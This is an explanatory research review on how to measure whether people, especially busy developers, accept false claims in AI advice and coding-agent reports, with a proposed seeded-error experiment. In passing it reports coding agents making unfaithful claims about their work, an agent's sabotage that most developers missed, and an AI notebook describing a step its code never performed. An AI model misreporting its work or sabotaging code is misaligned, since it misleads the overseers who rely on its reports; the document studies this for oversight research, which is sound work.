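Researchers need to measure both how often people switch to the AI's correct answer and how often they keep their own correct answer, because a change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more likely to switch to a correct AI answer when explanations used examples than when they used a case's features. But people who saw examples were also less likely to keep a correct answer than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with intervals running from about 1 point or less to more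 than 20.

The same 100 answers can also yield very different figures for "overreliance". She ended up with 15 of the AI's 30 wrong answers, which is 50%. She gave up 5 of the 20 correct answers that the AI contradicted, which is 25%. Those 5 are about 13% of her disagreements with the AI and 5% of all questions. Each figure is reasonable to report, but comparing one study's 50% with another's 5% would be a mistake.

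Even measures with the same name can differ. Bo and colleagues also counted people as correctly self-reliant when they kept a wrong answer instead of switching to a different wrong one. This matters for their logic questions, which had five options and a first-answer accuracy of only 36%.

Distraction can lower relative self-reliance without making anyone more gullible. Suppose a person keeps 90% of the correct answers she has worked out but only 50% of her lucky guesses. If she worked out 16 of her 20 correct answers and guessed the rest, she keeps 82% of them. If distraction means she worked out only 10 and guessed the other 10, she keeps 70%. She treats both types of answer as before, and giving up a guess is often sensible. Asking how confident she was in her first answer, or distracting her only after she has given it, would help to show whether more guessing explains the drop.

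### The cost of asking for a first answer

Weight of advice and the two switching measures all require people to give an answer before they see the advice, which makes them think about the question first. Ordinary use of AI often doesn't include this step. For example, a developer rarely predicts whether the tests will pass before she opens the agent's report, and she might read the report differently if she had to.

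Bo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a first answer may itself make people more careful. They asked for one because paid participants have little reason to care about the questions, and showing them the advice immediately could make overreliance look worse than it is among people already engaged in a task. In the experiment with alien medicines, people followed fewer poor recommendations when they had to answer first.

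Some experiments check that people have read the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After a first prediction, participants saw advice from one or more AIs and had to select the features that each AI had highlighted. This is useful for studying how people weigh several opinions. But if researchers added a second task to an experiment like this, they would probably underestimate the effect of distraction, because people couldn't skim or skip the advice.

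Researchers could instead ask a random half of participants for a first answer. Comparing the follow rates in the two halves would show how much asking for a first answer changes people's behaviour.

### Signs of checking

Logs can show whether someone opened a source or ran a test. These records help to explain why a person accepts false claims, because checking can fail at two points. If people accept whatever they don't check, then:

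share of false claims caught = share checked × share of those checked that she recognises as false

Suppose a developer normally checks 10 of 20 false reports, recognises 6 as false and accepts the other 14. When busy, she recognises only 3 and accepts 17. She may still be checking 10 reports but less well, or checking only 5 but just as well as before.

Clicks on cited sources are a poor measure of how often people check an AI assistant's claims. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Someone who hovers may read a preview and find it sufficient. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people often left linked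 sources unopened but engaged more with evidence shown within the page, such as under a dropdown button. A low click rate may therefore reflect the interface's design as much as the user's willingness to check.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer that was right half the time. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened. Only 1% of the pages that weren't AI tools were reached through the chatbot's own links, so counting clicks on those links would have missed nearly all of the checking.

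Whether people opened a page that wasn't an AI tool depended more on their habits than on the chatbot's answer. 82 people opened at least one such page for every question, while 63 never opened one. People were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong (p = .92), but they were more likely to when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

Opening more of these pages did not predict better answers. The chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes that often appear in search results, so a search could easily have seemed to confirm them. People who used other AI tools more were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the tools may not have been the reason.

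These habits may be less typical of ordinary use because the page had a web search button, participants knew that the extension was recording them, and many people dropped out when asked to install it. The extension also couldn't show what people read on a page, just as a log showing that a developer reran the tests doesn't show whether she read the output.

### Time spent reading

Reading time is easy to record but hard to interpret. If the developer has a report open for ten minutes during a meeting but spends eight of them listening, she reads for only two. A colleague who reads without interruption for four minutes reads for twice as long, but her logged time is less than half the developer's. An expert who spots the error immediately may also need only a short time.

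Extra time may also go into understanding the advice instead of judging it. Bo and colleagues compared ordinary advice with three altered versions. One added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted uncertain words, and the third left people to work out the AI's answer from its reasoning.

In the logic task, the reminder was the only version that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. People given the reminder followed 71% of the good advice, up from 66%, and resisted 56% of the bad advice, up from 44%. They spent about as long on the task as people given ordinary advice. People who had to work out the AI's answer spent much longer, nearly twice as long in the bean task. In that task, they resisted more bad advice but followed only 67% of the good advice instead of 91%, counting any movement towards the AI's estimate as following it.

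### Asking people what they believe

Logs don't show how sure a developer was when she merged a broken feature, so researchers have to ask her.

An "unsure" option or a multinomial model can help separate belief from guessing, as in the experiments on remembered labels. The "unsure" answers have to stay in the total. Suppose 20 of 100 distracted people believe a false claim, 20 reject it and 60 are unsure. Then 20% accept it, but leaving out the "unsure" answers would raise that to 50%, the same share as if half of the unsure people had guessed "true". A busy person may also press "unsure" just to move on, so a rise in "unsure" answers doesn't always mean more doubt.

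Ratings give more detail than a yes-or-no answer if people also rate true claims. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (*Catch Me if You Search*, 2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of correct and false answers from language models. People who saw ready-made search results rated the false answers lower than people without search results did, but did not rate the correct ones lower. People who had to search for themselves also rated the false answers lower, but rated the correct ones higher.

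Confidence ratings don't show whether people's confidence is justified. In Bo and colleagues' logic task, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored the AI than after they had made the right choice. Distraction may also lower people's confidence in all claims, so it helps to compare the drop for true claims with the drop for false ones.

### Testing a belief later

Ecker and colleagues' experiment with fact-checks suggested that a false claim can affect someone's reasoning even when she would call it false if asked. Researchers can detect this by later asking a question that depends on the claim without repeating it.

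Suppose an agent's report wrongly says that a new import function skips duplicate rows. An hour later, a researcher asks the developer how many records the function will create from a file of 100 rows, 10 of them duplicates. If she relies on the claim, she will answer 90 instead of 100. Some people would say 90 anyway, because they expect software to skip duplicates, so the test needs a comparison group that never saw the claim:

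effect of the claim = share of readers who answer 90 − share of non-readers who answer 90

If 50% of readers and 30% of non-readers answer 90, the claim has an effect of 20 percentage points.

Distraction can make this effect look too small. If half of the distracted readers never took in the claim, they will answer like non-readers, and the overall share will be 40%. That halves the measured effect, even though the people who took in the claim are just as likely to rely on it. Researchers can check who took it in by asking what the report said, but only after the question about the file, so that they don't remind anyone of the claim. They should also wait until people are no longer distracted before asking about the file, because otherwise the answers may reflect how well people reason while busy.

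### Trust ratings

Researchers often ask people how much they trust an AI, but the answer only weakly predicts what they do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of automation and found a low average correlation between trusting a system and depending on it. When researchers made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it.

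A trust questionnaire may not reveal that people rely more on automation when their workload is higher. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators handle several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' general trust in technology nor their trust in this system predicted how they used it, though such a small study could have missed a modest link. They were more likely to follow prompts to use the automation when they reported a higher workload. This may have been sensible, since they scored better when they used the automation more.

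Other studies find a stronger link. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on an AI followed its advice more often (r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation). In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in an AI's competence predicted whether people changed their decisions after talking to it, but other kinds of trust did not.

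Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more opened fewer non-AI pages and agreed more with the chatbot. They were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out. Participants rated their trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have influenced their ratings. Still, the result shows why a trust score can't measure good judgment, even when it predicts behaviour.

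### What studies report and leave out

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should.

| Measure | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

Final accuracy was the most common measure, but it can't show why an answer was right. Someone who copies every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without judging anything. More studies reported overreliance than underreliance, although overreliance is hard to interpret without also knowing underreliance.

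The review probably makes the field look better than it is, because it excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched.

Twenty of the 22 studies asked for a first answer before showing the advice, and 20 recruited lay people or online crowd workers. Most measured reliance in one-off interactions, with answers that were either right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance changes over time or how to measure it for open-ended output from generative AI. Coding agents' reports are open-ended, and a developer may read dozens of them in a week.

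In five studies, participants rated how mentally demanding the task was, but these ratings don't show what effect a second task would have. The table lists the questions researchers can answer with each measure and what else they need to record to study distraction.

| Question | Measure | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Do people adopt more false claims, or more claims of every kind? | Follow rates on wrong and correct answers | How people answer without the AI, both busy and not |
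| How far does advice move an estimate? | Weight of advice | Whether the advice was better than the first estimate, and whether people read it |
| Do people switch when the AI is right and keep their answer when it is wrong? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | Confidence in the first answer, and follow rates in a group that gives none |
| Do people look for evidence? | Sources opened and tests run | Other ways of checking, and how many false claims the checks catch |
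| How long do people spend on a report? | Reading time | What else they were doing |
| Do people believe a claim, or are they guessing? | Judgments with an "unsure" option, and confidence ratings | The same answers for true claims |
| Does a false claim affect later reasoning? | A later question that depends on the claim | Answers from people who never saw the claim, and whether readers remember it |
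| What do people think of the AI? | Trust ratings | What they do when it is right and when it is wrong |

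## How would one test this in real work?

The experiment on distraction and AI claims is still missing, but researchers have already tried most of its parts. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, 4 of which contained errors. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies unedited. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* (PCMedProject) adds that the researchers checked whether each physician's edits removed the error before the message was "sent". The task resembled the physicians' usual work, but they all had the same 18 messages, so the results can't show what distraction or a fuller inbox would do.

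These were seeded errors, false claims that researchers put into the work to see whether people catch them. The same method would also work for testing the developer in the meeting.

### Four groups of developers

Suppose a company copies one of its software projects and has AI agents make 110 small changes to the copy, each with a short report. Developers who know the project review 100 of these reports in their usual tool. They can merge each change, send it back or leave it for later, and they can open the test log with one click.

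Half of the developers review 20 reports a day for five days, and the others review all 100 in one sitting. In each half, some developers also follow a recorded meeting, pressing a key whenever someone agrees to do a task. The rest hear the same recording but may ignore it, so noise alone can't explain any difference between the two groups. The percentages below are invented to show how the results might look.

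| False claims accepted | 20 reports a day | 100 reports in one sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing only | 60% | 65% |
| Reviewing and following a meeting | 65% | 80% |

A study with only the first and last groups would show a gap of 20 points, but not whether the meeting or the pile of reports had caused it. With all four groups, the meeting raises acceptance by 5 points in short sittings and 15 in long ones, or 10 on average, and the long sitting also adds 10 on average. The difference between 5 and 15 is the interaction, which shows how much more harm distraction does when there is a lot to read.

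Airport security gives some reason to expect an interaction. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which people searching X-ray images of baggage had a detection rate that began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The European Union lets screeners do this work for only 20 minutes at a time, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session. The short sittings here also last 20 minutes, because each report stays on the screen for one minute.

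Every developer has one minute for each report, including those in the meeting, and nobody can finish early by clicking faster. This keeps the researchers from mistaking haste for distraction. Developers can also return to reports they left for later. After the recording stops, everyone gets an extra minute for every ten reports, and the researchers score both the first and final decisions.

A meeting is easier to control as a second task than a set of agents, because someone running three agents usually gets more reports than someone running one and has less time for each. A follow-up study could mix reports from three projects at the same fixed pace, so that participants switch between projects without getting more reports.

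### False claims with true twins

Thirty of the reports come in a true and a false version with the same wording. For example, both might read "all 14 tests pass", but the log shows 14 passes in the true version and 13 passes and a failure in the false one. For each developer, a computer picks ten of the thirty to show in the false version, ten to show in the true version and ten to leave out. The other 80 reports are true and the same for everyone.

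Comparing each false claim with an identically worded true one shows whether a busy developer accepts more claims of every kind or only more false ones. Because the wording is identical, the false claims can't have sounded more convincing than the true ones.

One report in ten is then false. That is more than the 2.9% of bags that contain a planted item in one airport's tests, but less than the 37% of real coding reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim. A lower rate might suit some kinds of work better, but it makes the study much longer. At 2.9%, a developer who spends a minute on each report would need almost six hours to see ten false ones. The rate has to be the same in all four groups, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

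Each block of 20 reports contains two false ones in random positions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a study by Dratsch and colleagues, suggests that the order matters. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice they thought came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy was 79.7% when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Some of that drop may come from the ten correct suggestions at the start, which gave readers more reason to trust the system than its later record justified.

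Random positions also allow a fair comparison of early and late reports. In Anthropic's approval experiment, hasty testers may have been more likely to reach the late prompts. Here every developer sees all 100 reports at the same speed. If those in the long sitting accept more false claims in the last block than in the first, it can't be because the careful ones didn't reach the last block.

### Did the meeting take up attention?

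A developer who ignores the meeting isn't distracted by it, even if she was told to listen. The researchers therefore count how many of the meeting's agreed tasks she caught and compare this with a small extra group that only listens. If she caught far fewer, the two tasks probably competed for her attention, or she gave up on the meeting. Asking her a question about the discussion every few minutes would help to tell these apart. The main analysis should still include everyone in their assigned group, because the people who stop listening may be the most careful about the other task.

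A day after each sitting, the researchers ask the developer indirect questions to find out what they believe, such as whether a certain function can handle an empty file. For comparison, they use the ten reports that the developer never saw.

Recording a judgment along with each action also helps. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score teaching videos with an AI's help. The experts first rated how much they agreed with each AI score, some of which the researchers had falsified, and could then change their own scores. In a random pair of one falsified and one sound score, the falsified one could be identified from the agreement ratings about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The developers could likewise rate their confidence in a claim after each decision.

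### How many people?

Suppose undistracted developers accept 60% of the false claims, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 70%. With the usual 5% threshold (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the number of independent judgments needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / 0.1² ≈ 356

Here 0.65 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

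Ten judgments by one person aren't independent, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. The design effect shows how many times more judgments this makes necessary:

design effect = 1 + (errors per person − 1) × within-person correlation

With ten errors per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The study then needs 356 × 2.8, or about 997, judgments per condition, which means 100 people per condition.

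| Seeded errors per person | Design effect | People per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 356 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 167 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 100 |
| 40 | 8.8 | 79 |

Increasing the number of errors per participant from one to ten reduces the required sample by 256 people per condition. A further increase to forty reduces it by only 21 more and, at the same error rate, makes the study four times as long.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and airport data suggest a much lower figure. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images of weapons and other banned items, shown to 728 screeners over four years. It took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean that differences in scores reflect only real differences between screeners. That implies a correlation of about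 0.02, in which case 42 people per condition would be enough.

But airports select, train and certify their screeners, which probably makes them more alike than AI users. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, many people looked for outside evidence on every question and many others never did. If the correlation were 0.4, the study would need about 164 people per condition, so the researchers should estimate the correlation in a pilot.

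With 100 people in each of the four groups, the study needs 400 developers. That is more than enough to detect a 10-point average effect of the meeting, because that comparison has 200 people on each side. Detecting an interaction takes far more people. The study would need about 200 in each group, or 800 in all, to detect that the meeting adds 10 points more in a long sitting than in short ones, as in the invented results. It would need about 3,200 in all to detect an interaction of 5 points.

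Testing each developer both with and without the meeting would require far fewer people, because differences between them would largely cancel out. If distraction affected everyone equally, about 30 people with ten errors in each condition could be enough to detect the 10-point rise. However, one condition can affect the next, a problem that separate groups avoid. Swaroop and colleagues found that people kept hurrying after the timer disappeared, and a developer who catches several errors in the quiet condition may stay suspicious during the meeting.

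### One error or ten?

A developer who catches a false claim may read the next report more carefully. Planting only one false claim per developer prevents this from affecting the results and makes the study less likely to raise suspicion. Anthropic's experiment similarly used one dangerous command per session. A study with four groups would need 1,424 developers, but each would have to review only a few reports before the false claim appeared.

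Testing each developer with a single error can show how groups differ, but it is almost useless for judging an individual. A developer who misses the error may be careless or may have looked away at the wrong moment. With ten errors and a correlation of 0.2 between results on any two errors, the reliability of a developer's score would be about 0.71. Buser and colleagues cite 0.7 as the minimum for a first indication and recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. If developers were as alike as airport screeners, ten errors would give a reliability of only about 0.19.

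The larger design can share one advantage of the smaller one if researchers separately compare how the groups responded to the first seeded error each person saw, before that person had caught any. If the meeting affects only how people respond to later errors, it may have worked by keeping them from becoming suspicious.

### People who expect a trap

Airport screeners know that the system plants items, and they learn at once whether they have found one. Even so, Buser and colleagues found that screeners who detected more planted items were also more likely to catch real ones. They compared the screeners' scores on planted items with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real banned items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted ones.

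Planted items can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed something unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener could learn to look for odd images instead of weapons, though the effect seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that items lying at an unnatural angle were easier to detect, and estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

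Developers can't identify the false reports this way, because the true and false versions have the same wording. But if developers suspect a trap, they could still distort the comparison. Those with only one task have more attention to spare for finding errors, so suspicion might lower their acceptance most and make the meeting look more harmful than it is. Feedback should wait until the end because it could also make developers suspicious.

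A study can still work if participants are told that the AI makes mistakes. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that its scores had been altered. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still did significantly worse on six invented cases than those given error-free suggestions.

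### Errors that are too obvious or too obscure

An error can't reveal an effect of distraction if everyone catches it or nobody does. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, show how hard it is to judge in advance whether an error will be too easy or too hard to catch. They planted eight defects in an AI-written analysis plan and code notebook, which 20 professionals then reviewed without AI help.

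Fourteen people caught the easiest defect, the plan's omission of employees who never used the product it was about. Between 5 and 12 people caught each of the other four defects stated in the text. Three defects could be found only by comparing the notebook's presentation or claims with the evidence. Three people caught one of these, a misleading chart scale, and nobody caught the other two. One of the two missed defects was a description of a cleaning step that the notebook's code didn't perform, which is similar to an agent falsely reporting that it has done something.

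Long and colleagues describe an even harder case, an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. If 94% miss an error when they aren't distracted, distraction can raise the miss rate by at most 6 percentage points. Easy errors are also a problem, because measuring people reliably can take more trials. As the airport's screeners came to find more of the planted items, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

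The researchers should first test the false reports on developers who have plenty of time and know that some are wrong. If most of these developers can't find an error, inattention doesn't explain why they miss it. A second trial under ordinary conditions would show which errors people catch some of the time. Dong and colleagues screened their material in a similar way, dropping 8 of 34 planted errors because the experts disagreed about the right score or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video.

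Omissions need a test separate from the one for false claims. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to identify because the reader has to notice what is missing. A report that leaves out a failed test also differs from one that says the test passed, and if a study counted them together, it would be unclear what people had accepted.

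It also helps to use mistakes that agents have really made in the test. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on AI-written database queries. Depending on the type of check, they held back 70% to 100% of the planted errors, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI had produced itself. People may respond differently from software, but they could also find invented errors easier to catch.

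### Consent and harm

A seeded error can become a real one if nobody catches it, so the developers work on a copy of the project, and nothing they merge reaches customers. Medicine needs the same separation. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a test system for AI-drafted patient messages that is separate from live health records. If a company insists on testing in live work, it should either change only the text the reviewer sees or have a second safeguard that removes every seeded error before anyone can act on it.

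Describing a planted false claim in full would show participants where to look. Researchers can instead ask for consent to a study of how people review AI reports, and explain that the AI may be wrong, that researchers will log what participants open, and that participants will learn some of the study's purpose only at the end. An ethics committee should approve the consent wording and the decision to withhold the rest.

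Afterwards, the researchers tell each developer which reports were false and what was true, and let her withdraw her data. Ecker and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may forget a correction and go on using the false claim, so she should get the corrections in writing. Her employer should see only group results. Airports do send screeners for retraining if they miss too many planted items, but an airport may have hundreds of results for each screener, while this study would have only ten for each developer.

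### Why AI personas can't take the test

Having a language model play the developers would be faster. Glinkowski (2026) used this method in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Too Distracted to Think Straight?*, after failing to get ethics approval to study people. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking played 159 young adults, who each judged ten AI-written statements, half of them false. The simulated participants were 87% accurate with no second task, 84% with one small task and 80% with three.

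The prompt included instructions to produce this apparent effect of distraction. With three tasks, the model was told that its attention was partly occupied, that it should answer quickly, and that it might miss words such as "always" or "only" if the persona plausibly would. With no second task, it was told that it could read the statements normally. The model also received the correct answers so that it could score itself. It therefore had to predict which mistakes a distracted person might make, rather than make mistakes because it was distracted.

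Other details support the same conclusion. All 53 personas in the hardest condition rated their mental load as exactly 6 out of 7, which would be very unlikely among 53 people. In trial runs, a smaller model playing the personas got every answer right. The thesis also reports accuracy for true and false statements together, so even for the personas it doesn't show whether they accepted more falsehoods.

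Adding more personas would only measure more precisely how one model responds to one prompt. Glinkowski calls personas exploratory tools that can't replace people. They could help the researchers find unclear instructions or broken software before the first developer takes part.

### Predictions to write down first

The explanations for why busy people might accept more of an assistant's claims lead to different predictions, which the researchers should publish before collecting any data. To help separate the explanations, the test log could open automatically for a random half of the reports. If the meeting affects what developers accept only when they have to open the log themselves, it probably does so by making them check less. Developers can still ignore an open log, so this wouldn't separate the explanations perfectly.

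| Explanation | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spinozan account | The meeting raises acceptance of false claims but not true ones, even when the log is open, and next-day answers follow the false claims | Developers in the meeting leave more reports for later instead of merging them, or accept fewer true claims |
| Less deliberation | Developers in the meeting merge more false reports that look right at first, and send them back if they get a second look | A second look makes no difference |
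| Automation complacency | Developers in the meeting look at fewer logs, while those who only review keep looking | Everyone looks at the logs equally often |
| Rationed checking | Developers in the meeting open fewer logs, but a bonus for catching errors makes them open more | A larger bonus changes nothing |

Blocked counterarguing isn't in the table because a bare "all tests pass" contains no argument to counter. To test it, the researchers would need extra groups, some given reports with strong reasons and others given reports with weak ones. They could then see whether the meeting makes the strong reasons less convincing.

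If people become more likely to accept true and false claims alike, that wouldn't favour the Spinozan account. If they accept more false claims only towards the end of the long sitting, and the increase is the same with or without the meeting, the cause is the volume of reports.

A statistically insignificant result wouldn't show that distraction has no effect. With 400 developers and a correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the meeting's average effect would extend about 5 points either way. If the estimate were close to zero, the study could rule out a rise of 10 points but not one of 3 or 4. Even ruling out 10 points would require evidence that the developers had followed the meeting, and that they caught some of the seeded errors and missed others.
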